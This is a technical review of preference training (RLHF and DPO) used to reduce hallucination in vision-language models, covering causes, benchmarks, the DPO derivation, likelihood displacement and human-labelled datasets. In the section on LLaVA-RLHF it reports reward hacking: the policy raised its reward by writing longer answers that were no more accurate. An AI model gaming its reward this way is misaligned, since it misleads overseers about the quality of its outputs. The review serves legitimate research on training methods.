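# Preference training against hallucination in multimodal models: methods, data costs and results

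## What is hallucination in a multimodal model, and how is it measured?

A multimodal model takes in images, video or audio along with text and replies in text. A hallucination is a statement in the reply that the image, video or audio does not support. For example, the model might describe a laptop on an empty desk or count four birds in a picture of three. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) divides such errors into objects that are not there, wrong attributes of real objects (colour, shape, number) and wrong relations between objects.

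Hallucination is common in multimodal models. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues had people check responses from GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading image-reading model of late 2023, and found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of them. Small open models have improved less since then than one might expect. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators found at least one hallucination in 80% of the captions written by InternVL3-8B, compared with 81% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model. The gap is slightly wider when counted by sentence, at 15.0% compared with 18.3%.

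Preference training is one family of remedies for hallucination. It trains the model on pairs of responses to the same input, one preferred and one rejected, so that it learns to favour the preferred one. To judge whether this works, it helps to know why these models hallucinate and what the published scores measure.

### How a vision-language model is built and trained

Most of the research concerns vision-language models, which take images and text as input and write text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, the best-known open model of this kind. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still uses LLaVA to explain the basic design, which has three parts.

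The image encoder turns a picture into vectors, lists of numbers that record what each patch of it looks like. LLaVA uses the encoder from CLIP, an earlier model trained to match pictures with captions. The connector then converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix W, which multiplies the image vectors Z to produce a sequence of "visual tokens", H = WZ. The language model takes the visual tokens and the user's words as input and generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

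The encoder and the language model each arrive already trained on their own kind of data, and two further stages join them. In pre-training, Liu and colleagues used 595,000 pairs of images and captions and adjusted only W, so that the language model could reproduce a caption from the visual tokens. In supervised fine-tuning they used 158,000 examples of instructions with good responses, and adjusted both W and the language model. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout. Both stages maximise the same quantity, the probability of the target response given the image and the instruction:

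$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{instruction}, x_{<i})$$

Here L is the length of the response, and each factor is the probability of the correct next token given everything before it. This objective raises the probability of the target text whether or not the text describes the picture accurately, and it includes no examples of responses to avoid.

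Most published work on preference training against hallucination uses LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, as its base model (the model before preference training). LLaVA-1.5 replaces LLaVA's matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. According to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), its two training stages took about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100 chips, or about 200 chip-hours in total. A university group can manage a run of that size, which probably explains part of the model's popularity.

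### Why models hallucinate

The oldest explanation is that the language model fills in things that usually appear together. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, tested this on captioning systems that predate large language models. They trained two helper models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. The image model predicted objects from the image alone, and the word model predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. When a captioner wrote "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork, the word model predicted the fork but the image model did not. Among simplified versions of one captioning system, those that hallucinated more made errors closer to the word model's predictions.

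In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in four newer models. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common objects in COCO. In pictures that contained a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear alongside one. The first figure is weaker evidence because those ten objects also account for much of the dataset, so a model that erred on a fixed share of all its mentions might show the same concentration. The second is harder to explain this way, and it fits the results of the 2018 experiment.

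A second explanation is that models learn to hallucinate from errors in their training text. When Liu and colleagues built LLaVA, GPT-4 could not yet take images through its public interface. They instead gave it human-written captions and a list of labelled boxes for each photograph, and asked it to write conversations and descriptions as if it could see the picture. Any detail GPT-4 added beyond the captions and boxes was a guess, which LLaVA then learned to reproduce. Yu and colleagues point to the same problem in captions collected from the web. They also note that training images are routinely cropped at random, which can remove an object that the text still mentions.

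Li and colleagues offer some indirect support. InstructBLIP, which was trained on data from a wide range of existing public datasets, included a hallucinated object in 3.7% of its captions, compared with 32.7% for LLaVA. But its captions were also about an eighth as long, which gave it fewer chances to make a mistake.

The third explanation would hold even if every training caption were accurate. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, argue that imitation itself leads to hallucination, because whoever writes the target response does not know what the model can make out in the image. Suppose the response correctly quotes a distant sign, but the encoder's features are too coarse to represent the letters. Training still rewards the exact words. The model cannot learn to read the sign from this, so it learns to produce confident wording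 when it sees something that looks like a sign.

One small test is relevant to choosing between the second and third accounts. Sun and colleagues used a reward model (a model trained on human preferences to score responses) to discard the worst-scoring 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data, then retrained LLaVA on the rest. Its scores on two hallucination benchmarks barely changed. Imitation may be the main problem, because even cleaner examples don't show the model what to avoid, or the reward model may have been bad at spotting hallucinations. Sun and colleagues allow for both explanations.

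### Scoring a caption by hand

Most of the automatic measures descend from CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in the same 2018 paper. An invented example shows how it works. Take a photograph of a park whose annotations list eight objects: a person, a dog, a bench, a bicycle, a backpack, a bottle, a car and an umbrella. The bicycle is red. A model writes:

"A man sits on a bench beside his dog, with a blue bicycle behind him and a frisbee on the grass."

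The scoring program picks out the nouns and uses a list of synonyms to map them onto the 80 COCO objects. "Man" becomes "person". The program ignores "grass" because it is not one of the 80. That leaves five mentioned objects (person, bench, dog, bicycle and frisbee), of which only the frisbee is missing from the annotations.

- Object-level CHAIR (CHAIRi) is hallucinated objects divided by all objects mentioned: 1/5, or 20%.
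- Response-level CHAIR (CHAIRs) is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object. This caption counts as one such response. If 30 captions in a set of 100 are like it, the score is 30%.
- Coverage is the share of the annotated objects that the response mentions: 4/8, or 50%.

The hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination. CHAIRs is a hallucination rate that covers only objects on a set list. If a caption wrongly describes a bicycle as blue, a human judge would mark a hallucination, but CHAIR would count the bicycle as correct.

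Cutting the caption to "A man sits on a bench beside his dog" lowers both CHAIR scores to zero, but it also lowers coverage from 50% to 37.5%. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports recall, another name for coverage, alongside the two CHAIR scores.

CHAIR scores also depend on the prompt. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption". Researchers now typically ask for much more text. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses a prompt for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens. CHAIR scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the prompt and length limit match.

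### What the common benchmarks ask and report

Object HalBench applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of COCO images. It reports a response-level rate and a mention-level rate, which correspond to CHAIRs and CHAIRi.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built AMBER to avoid the expense of a human or GPT-4 judge. It has 1,004 images with annotations for 337 kinds of object. In the first part, the model answers the prompt "Describe this image." AMBER then reports object-level CHAIR, coverage ("Cover"), the hallucination rate for objects ("Hal") and "Cog", the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed as likely hallucinations for that scene. The second part has 14,216 yes/no questions about existence, attributes and relations. When Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different lengths, coverage and the hallucination rate both rose with length.

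POPE, from Li and colleagues, tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of having them write descriptions. The original version has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. The other half are about absent objects, chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). Models do worst on the adversarial set, as the co-occurrence explanation predicts. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version with 27,000 questions over three image collections, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE.

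POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall, and it treats "yes" as the positive answer. One early model answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial sets and still scored 66.7. AMBER computes precision and recall on the questions whose correct answer is no, so a model that always answered yes would have a recall of zero.

MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended questions across twelve topics and eight question types, such as counting, spatial relations and questions about an absent object. They made the set hard by choosing questions on which an early LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 rates each response without seeing the image, using the question, the names of the objects in the picture and a human-written answer. In later use, the scale runs from 0 to 6. In a check on two models' responses, GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time on whether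 a response contained a hallucination. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 less reliable and had people check for hallucinations instead.

MHumanEval relies entirely on human judges. Its 146 samples are the 96 from MMHal-Bench and 50 from Object HalBench. Annotators mark each hallucinated stretch of text and label it as an error of object, position, number or another kind. The benchmark reports the share of responses that contain each type of error and the share that contain any error.

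The hallucination rates of two models in late 2023 show how much the choice of benchmark matters. The AMBER figures come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Yu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What counts as a hallucination | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | Listed objects only | 46.3% | 13.6% |
| AMBER (Hal) | Listed objects only | 36.4% | 30.7% |
| MMHal-Bench, human judges | Any kind | 52.1% | 31.3% |
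| MHumanEval | Any kind | 61.0% | 45.9% |

GPT-4V is ahead in every row, but its lead ranges from about 6 points to 33. A model can also have a higher hallucination rate because it describes more of the image, which gives it more chances to make an error. On AMBER, 30.7% of GPT-4V's responses contained a hallucinated object, against 23.6% for Qwen-VL, a smaller open model. But GPT-4V covered 67.1% of the annotated objects to Qwen-VL's 49.4%, and a smaller share of the objects it named were wrong (4.6% against 5.5%).

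### The dispute over preference training

The case for preference training is that it supplies rejected responses, which supervised fine-tuning lacks. Yu and colleagues trained a model on 1,400 responses that people had corrected, and brought its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 12.2%, the lowest of any open model in their comparison.

The main objection to Sun and colleagues' method is the amount of computation it requires. Their 10,000 human comparisons cost only $3,000, or thirty cents each, but they then ran reinforcement learning with four models in memory at once. Yu and colleagues criticise that procedure as complex and computationally demanding, and use a simpler one.

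Other methods may achieve similar gains at lower cost. Contrastive decoding, for instance, leaves the model unchanged but subtracts the scores it gives when its input is degraded before picking each word. *Attention Reallocation* (2025), which has "zero-cost" in its full title, reports the best hallucination scores on AMBER in most of the settings it compares, usually with no loss of coverage. If such methods can match preference training on the same base model at the same coverage, there is little reason to pay for the labels, let alone the reinforcement learning.

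## How does a model learn from preferred and rejected responses?

Each entry in a preference dataset contains an input $x$ (an image and a prompt), a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser". There are two main ways to train on such data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the pairs of responses, then trains the vision-language model to score well on it, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the vision-language model directly on the pairs, without fitting a reward model. Both methods start from the same objective.

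### What the rejected response adds

Supervised fine-tuning would use only the preferred response, $y_w$. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small text-only model, on just the preferred replies from a dialogue dataset. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies rose together, probably because the model was learning what a dialogue reply looks like, and both kinds of reply fit that pattern.

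Training on a target text raises the probability of each target token and lowers the alternatives at that position, but only following the target's own wording. For example, a model may tend to end its descriptions of parks with a frisbee that isn't in the image. If the target caption describes the scene differently, training never reaches the point where the model makes this mistake. A rejected response sampled from the model includes that point, so training can lower the probability of the frisbee directly.

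*Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that the rejected half of the data provides much of the benefit. The method trains a copy of LLaVA-1.5's connector on hallucinated responses alone, then subtracts the scores this copy produces when the model chooses each word. This raised accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, from 39.2 to 40.4. Training on the preferred responses alone brought only marginal gains. The effect is small, though, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 70%, while DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 65%.

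### Turning preferences into a reward

To learn from comparisons, one needs a rule that connects them to a score. Both routes use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

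If two responses to a prompt have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these chances the same, and DPO relies on this.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Sun and colleagues built theirs from their own fine-tuned version of LLaVA, with an extra layer that turns the vector for the last token into a single number. Training picks the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable, by minimising

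$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. This is ordinary two-way classification: given two responses, predict which one the annotator chose.

### The shared objective, and how PPO pursues it

The model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the base model. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

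$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy produces responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

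The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce odd responses that score well but are bad, a failure known as reward hacking. This is a real danger with images, since Sun and colleagues found in their first experiments that the reward model sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations.

PPO optimizes this objective by trial and error. At each step, the policy generates new responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each finished response. A separate value model estimates the final score at every token. PPO raises the probability of a response's tokens if the response scores higher than estimated and lowers it if the response scores lower. It also limits how much one update can change the policy. It then discards the responses and repeats the process.

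PPO takes a lot of memory and computing. According to *Efficient RLHF* (2023), it needs at least four models: policy, reference, reward and value. Sun and colleagues trained a policy of 7 billion parameters with reward and value models of 13 billion each. To fit everything on one chip, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They ran about 500 steps with 512 responses each, or roughly 256,000 generated responses in total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that generating responses takes about 60% of PPO's computing.

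### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the objective has an exact solution and uses it to eliminate the reward model. The derivation takes five steps.

1. Write the KL penalty out, so that the whole objective is one average over the policy's responses: $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\big]$. Maximising this is the same as minimising $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\big]$.

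2. Define a new distribution that takes the reference model and boosts each response according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

3. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself.

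4. This isn't yet usable, because nobody can sum over every possible response to compute $Z(x)$. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

5. Put this into the Bradley-Terry model. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, and only the difference in rewards counts, so it cancels. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi_\theta$ and train it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible:

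$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward $\hat r$ in place of the reward. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability since training began. For a vision-language model, the only change is that $x$ includes the image.

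DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of pairs, and it generates nothing during training. Since the pairs never change, one can run the reference model over them once, store the results and unload the model. The memory figures below are based on the byte counts in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). They assume that the policy has 7 billion parameters, all of them trained, and that the other models are the same size. They exclude the memory used for generation.

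| Route | Models in training | Frozen models | Data | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None | Fixed responses | 126 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | Fixed pairs | 140 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | Fresh responses at every step | 280 GB |

Online DPO is a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss but samples new pairs from the policy as it trains and has another model judge them.

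### What an update does

The gradient shows how training treats each response:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\Big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. Each update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The weight is one half at the start, when policy and reference are identical, and shrinks as the pair comes into the right order. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version with no such weight, and on a summarisation task it produced long strings of the word "when".

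An invented example with $\beta = 0.1$, the default value in their paper, makes this concrete. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred caption a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −41, so that it slightly favours the caption with the hallucination. Two training runs end differently:

| | Reference | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, log-probability | −42 | −40 | −45 |
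| Rejected response, log-probability | −41 | −45 | −51 |
| Margin (difference in implicit reward) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

In run A, the log-probability of the preferred response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 4, as intended. The preferred response is now about seven times as likely as before. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 4) = 0.6, and the loss is −log σ(0.6), about 0.44.

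In run B, the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 3 and that of the rejected response by 10. The margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 10) = 0.7 and the loss is about 0.40. Run B has the lower DPO loss, even though the preferred response is now only a twentieth as likely as it was before training.

### Likelihood displacement

Run B is an example of likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls while the preferred responses become less likely on average. This is a common finding, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO lowering the probability of both responses. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two responses. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero is enough to minimise the loss, almost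 regardless of what happens to the preferred one.

Probabilities add up to one, so if the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, other responses must become more likely. The training pair does not determine which ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the outcome benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced a catastrophic case by training the small language model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

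Their explanation relies on the vector that a language model stores for each token. A DPO update favours tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, presumably including the negation, and the remainder can point towards quite different words.

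For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measured how similar the model's internal vectors were for the preferred and rejected responses. They trained on sets of 512 pairs at different levels of similarity. The more similar the pairs were, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, and with the least similar pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict these changes.

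That last result matters for hallucination data, where the preferred response is often a light correction of the rejected one. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training on such pairs can make correct words less likely, because DPO pushes down everything in the rejected response, including words that also appear in the preferred one. The vision-language model would then fall back on what usually appears in text. This is plausible, but a large overlap in wording doesn't by itself show that a pair will cause displacement.

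Huang and colleagues also tracked the implicit rewards while training InternVL3-14B, an open model from 2025, on 320,000 pairs. Under DPO, the reward for preferred responses rose at first, then fell back to about +2, while the reward for rejected responses fell to about −25. They call this likelihood displacement, but the implicit reward starts at zero, so at +2 the preferred responses were still more likely than before training. They had lost only part of an early gain, which is a milder effect than in run B.

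Even so, DPO lowered the model's score on POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects, from 88.5 to 86.9. With a modified loss that pushes down the rejected response less once the gap between it and the preferred response is wide enough, the model scored 89.2. Removing only that change returned the score to 86.9. This is decent evidence that pushing down rejected responses too hard does harm, at least with the private dataset used here.

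One common remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response to the DPO loss. Razin and colleagues tested this on harmful requests. Refusals were labelled as preferable to harmful answers, but in most pairs both responses were refusals, and DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. The extra term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate further. Cho and colleagues point out that at common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the new term), the extra term pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so training becomes mostly imitation again.

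### Preferred responses the model would never write

DPO's fixed dataset creates a second weakness, which PPO largely avoids. In step 2 of the derivation, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that increases with reward. A response with a probability near zero under the reference model therefore stays near zero unless its reward is enormous. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, conclude that a model cannot learn a strictly off-policy response, one the reference model would essentially never produce. This is slightly overstated, since a language model gives every response some probability, but the gradient also suggests that such responses are hard to learn.

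Suppose an expert's caption has a log-probability of −200, while the model's own captions of similar length have log-probabilities near −42. A few updates might raise the expert caption's log-probability to −150. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then 5, even if the rejected response's log-probability hasn't changed, and the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. Training on this pair has almost stopped, although the model is still very unlikely to write the expert's caption.

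PPO avoids this because it learns from responses the policy has just written. Sampling the pairs from the base model gives DPO some of the same benefit. But Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* that even those pairs go out of date, because the policy changes during training while the dataset stays fixed.

### One label for a whole response

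A hallucination is usually a phrase, but the preference label applies to the entire response. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and DPO gives every term the same weight. Annotators corrected 1,400 responses for Yu and colleagues, and these averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Most of each rejected response was therefore fine, but the loss does not distinguish the hallucinated parts from the rest.

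How much this matters depends on the pair. If two captions are identical except that one has a "red bicycle" and the other a "blue bicycle", every token before the colour has the same probability in both, so those terms cancel exactly in the margin and in the gradient. The colour itself gets a clear signal. The gradients for the words after it largely cancel, but not exactly, because those words follow different text.

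Two captions written independently differ in length, order, vocabulary and the objects they mention, and an update lowers the probability of every token in the rejected one, accurate or not. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two such responses into three parts: the behaviour people prefer, superficial features that happen to go along with it, and random variation in wording. Averaging out the random variation takes more labeled pairs, but more pairs don't remove the effect of the superficial features. If preferred captions tend to be shorter, for example, the model can learn to write shorter captions without learning to describe the image more accurately.

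The label can also reward a hallucination. Sun and colleagues gave their annotators an example with two descriptions of a city street. The first mentions parked vehicles that aren't there, and the second wrongly mentions a man holding an umbrella. The example marks the second as better because it has fewer errors. A DPO update on that pair would push up the probability of the whole second description, including the umbrella.

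PPO has the same problem. Sun and colleagues' reward model gives one score to the whole response, so the value model has to learn from many examples which tokens tend to lead to a low score. Yu and colleagues instead had annotators correct the wrong phrases directly, and used a modified DPO loss that gives those phrases extra weight.

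## What do human preference labels cost, and what do they achieve?

Annotators can label a hallucination by choosing the better of two responses, by marking the wrong phrases in one response, or by rewriting those phrases to fit the image. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists human-labelled datasets ranging from 1,400 corrected responses to 120,000 ranked pairs. Dataset size is a poor guide to results, since training on the 1,400 corrections reduced hallucination far more than training on the 120,000 pairs, though the base models were different.

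### Ranking two responses: LLaVA-RLHF

Sun and colleagues built LLaVA-RLHF, the first vision-language model trained with RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 98,000 of its original conversations and 122,000 examples from three human-labelled datasets, then had the fine-tuned model write new versions of the last reply in 10,000 held-out conversations. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared these versions in pairs.

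On the form, workers first chose the response with fewer hallucinations, given the image. They chose the response that was "more helpful or less incorrect" only if they called the first question a tie. The instructions also put honesty first, so workers were supposed to prefer a dull answer without hallucinations to an engaging answer with one.

The form included three worked examples. One, which compares two answers about a sleeping cat, contradicts itself as printed in the paper. According to the explanation, the first answer wrongly places the cat's paws under its chest and the second is accurate, yet the first is labeled as having fewer hallucinations. If workers saw this version, it would have added some noise to their labels.

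All 10,000 comparisons went into a single reward model, so its training data doesn't distinguish responses that won on accuracy from those that tied on accuracy and won on helpfulness. The 13-billion-parameter reward model took images of 336 by 336 pixels, while the smaller of the two policies took images of 256 by 256.

Sun and colleagues then ran PPO on about 72,000 prompts: 50,000 from LLaVA's conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. They used only the opening question of each conversation, because later turns build on earlier replies that may already contain hallucinations.

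### How the policy gamed the reward

Plain RLHF did not improve the model's score on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy raising its reward during PPO by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. The form may have contributed, because workers settled ties by helpfulness and people often find longer answers more helpful. A reward model that misses many hallucinations can still respond to length.

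Their remedy, factually augmented RLHF, gives the reward model text to check the response against. For COCO photographs, this text is the five captions people had already written for each image. For multiple-choice questions, it is three written explanations of the answer. The reward model trains on the same 10,000 comparisons with this text added, and receives the text again when it scores the policy's responses. If a response describes a dog and none of the captions mentions one, that mismatch can lead the reward model to lower the score even if it cannot identify the animal in the picture.

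They also added rewards and penalties that a simple program can compute. A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earns 2 points and an incorrect one earns nothing. An incomplete response loses 8. The adjustment for length is

$$c \times \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{896}$$

where 896 is the maximum length. The coefficient $c$ is −10 for general questions and −40 for detailed descriptions, so a description of 300 tokens loses 13.4 points and one of 150 tokens loses 6.7. For complex reasoning questions $c$ is +2.5, which slightly rewards length.

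The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter policy. LLaVA-Bench measures general answer quality, as rated by GPT-4 relative to its own answers.

| Training | Reward model | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | LLaVA-Bench | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Plain RLHF | 13B | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 |
| Augmented RLHF | 13B | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 |

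With plain RLHF, the larger reward model greatly improved general quality but did not improve results on MMHal-Bench. This would be expected if the policy had learned to write fuller answers that were no more accurate. The augmented version did better, but it introduced several changes at once, so the table doesn't show the separate effects of the captions and the penalties.

Even the rise to 2.1 came from more informative answers rather than fewer hallucinations. On this scale, responses with a hallucination score from 0 to 2 and responses without one score from 3 to 6, with more points in each range for being informative. Fine-tuning lowered the share of responses with a hallucination from 76% to 67%, and after augmented RLHF it was 68%. For the 13-billion-parameter policy, the share went from 55% to 57%. With 96 questions, these increases amount to one or two responses. More informative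 answers with no meaningful increase in errors are useful, but the workers' first question was meant to reduce hallucinations.

The $3,000 also excludes the human work in earlier annotation projects, which supplied all the captions, explanations and correct answers. Anyone using the method on new images would have to pay for those as well.

### Marking the wrong phrases: M-HalDetect

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, collected labels that show where the errors are. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, has four InstructBLIP descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators marked parts of each description as accurate, inaccurate, unsure or "analysis", meaning a subjective comment, such as one about the mood of a street. To qualify, they had to score at least 85% on example tasks. Unmarked words counted as accurate,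 which saved time but may have let some errors through.

This dataset has no preferred and rejected responses, so Gunjal and colleagues adapted DPO to work on single segments. With $\hat r$ as the implicit reward from the previous section, the loss for one segment is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\hat r) & \text{if the segment is accurate} \\ -\log \sigma(-\hat r) & \text{if it is inaccurate} \end{cases}$$

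The input for each segment includes the description up to that point. Training raises the probability of accurate segments and lowers that of inaccurate ones, while analysis segments are excluded from the loss. The loss has a weaker theoretical basis than DPO because the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't cancel with a single segment and is in effect set to zero.

Annotators then checked new descriptions of 50 other images. Leaving out analysis, 71% of the content was accurate before training and 83% after it, so the inaccurate share fell by about two-fifths. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a reward model on the labels and used it to pick the best of 64 sampled descriptions. That raised the accurate share to 87% without changing InstructBLIP, but generating 64 descriptions for every answer is too slow for most uses. The reward model also helped with two other models' responses, which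 suggests that span labels are useful for models other than the one that wrote the labelled text.

In one variant of the training, Gunjal and colleagues treated analysis as undesirable too, and the accurate share was 70%, no better than before training. The labels marked text to avoid but didn't supply any replacement text. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that, because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, making that sentence less likely also made the model less likely to stop, so it kept writing after it had run out of accurate things to mention.

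Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the successful version's descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. Their measure would not detect this, since a vague statement can be accurate.

### Rewriting the wrong phrases: RLHF-V

Yu and colleagues object to ranking because it can leave the right answer unknown. In their example, two descriptions of a clock tower give the time as 11:50 and about 11:20, but the clock reads 15:26. Whichever description is ranked higher, the model learns to prefer a wrong time. They make a similar objection to the labels of Gunjal and colleagues, which would mark both times as wrong without supplying the right one.

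For RLHF-V, annotators rewrote only the wrong segments of each response. The original and corrected responses form a preference pair, with the corrected one preferred. The responses came from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 that also served as the base model. The 1,400 responses contain about 3,700 corrected segments. Objects account for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17% and attributes for 10%, with actions and miscellaneous errors making up the rest.

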